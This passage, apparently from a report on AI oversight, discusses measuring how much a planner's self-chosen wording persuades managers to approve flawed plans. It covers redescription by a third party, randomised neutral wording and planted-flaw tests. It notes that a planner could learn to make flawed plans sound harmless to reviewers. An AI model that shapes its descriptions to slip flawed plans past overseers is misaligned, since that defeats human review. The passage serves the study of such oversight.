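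Measuring the worst version requires enough decisions on sound and flawed plans for every version, and the worst of several noisy results will look worse than it is. With 120 decisions on flawed plans per version, as in the rotated layout, each approval rate has a standard error of at least 4.5 points. Even if four versions were equally persuasive, the one with the most approvals of flawed plans would appear about 5 points worse than average by luck. The analyst can avoid this by using half the decisions to identify the worst version and the other half to measure it, but the estimate will be less precise.

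A worst case also covers only the versions tested. A planner who tries 20 new wordings may find a more persuasive one. With a standard deviation of 11 points between wordings, the projected gain from the best-of-k calculation is up to 21 points. The organisation could report this figure as a rough warning.

A third party could instead describe every plan again, so that managers never see the planner's wording, but this takes time on every request. Twenty minutes may be reasonable for a database migration but is impossible for hundreds of permission prompts a day. Software could do the work faster, but it also makes mistakes, as the missed violations in the test of Hossain and colleagues' ledger showed.

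The third party should work from the plan itself, including the commands and test results, and not just reword the planner's description. It also needs the authority to order tests that nobody has run. Over time, a planner may learn which kinds of plan sound harmless in the third party's usual style and adapt its plans accordingly. Using several independent writers would make this harder.

Randomising the wording on a sample of live decisions takes less work. Suppose the shop receives 10,000 requests a year and, in a random 5 percent of them, replaces the planner's description with a neutral one written independently. If managers approve 75 percent of the requests with planners' descriptions and 65 percent of those with neutral ones, the 10-point difference estimates how much planners gain by choosing their own words. With 500 neutral descriptions, the 95 percent interval would extend about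 4 points either way, or somewhat more if a few managers make most of the decisions.

The draw must take place after the planner submits the request, because a planner who knew which requests were in the sample could handle those differently. Someone also has to check that each new description keeps every relevant fact. The shop would then have to redescribe only 500 requests instead of 10,000, but the other 9,500 decisions would still depend on the planners' wording.

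The sample is also much more useful for estimating approval rates than for assessing safety. If one request in 100 is flawed, only about five of the 500 neutral descriptions will concern flawed plans, far too few to show whether neutral wording helps managers catch them. The shop would have to add plans with planted flaws, each described in both the planners' style and the neutral one. If the planner is an AI agent, it should write the persuasive versions, because a human imitation may be less persuasive than what managers see in practice.
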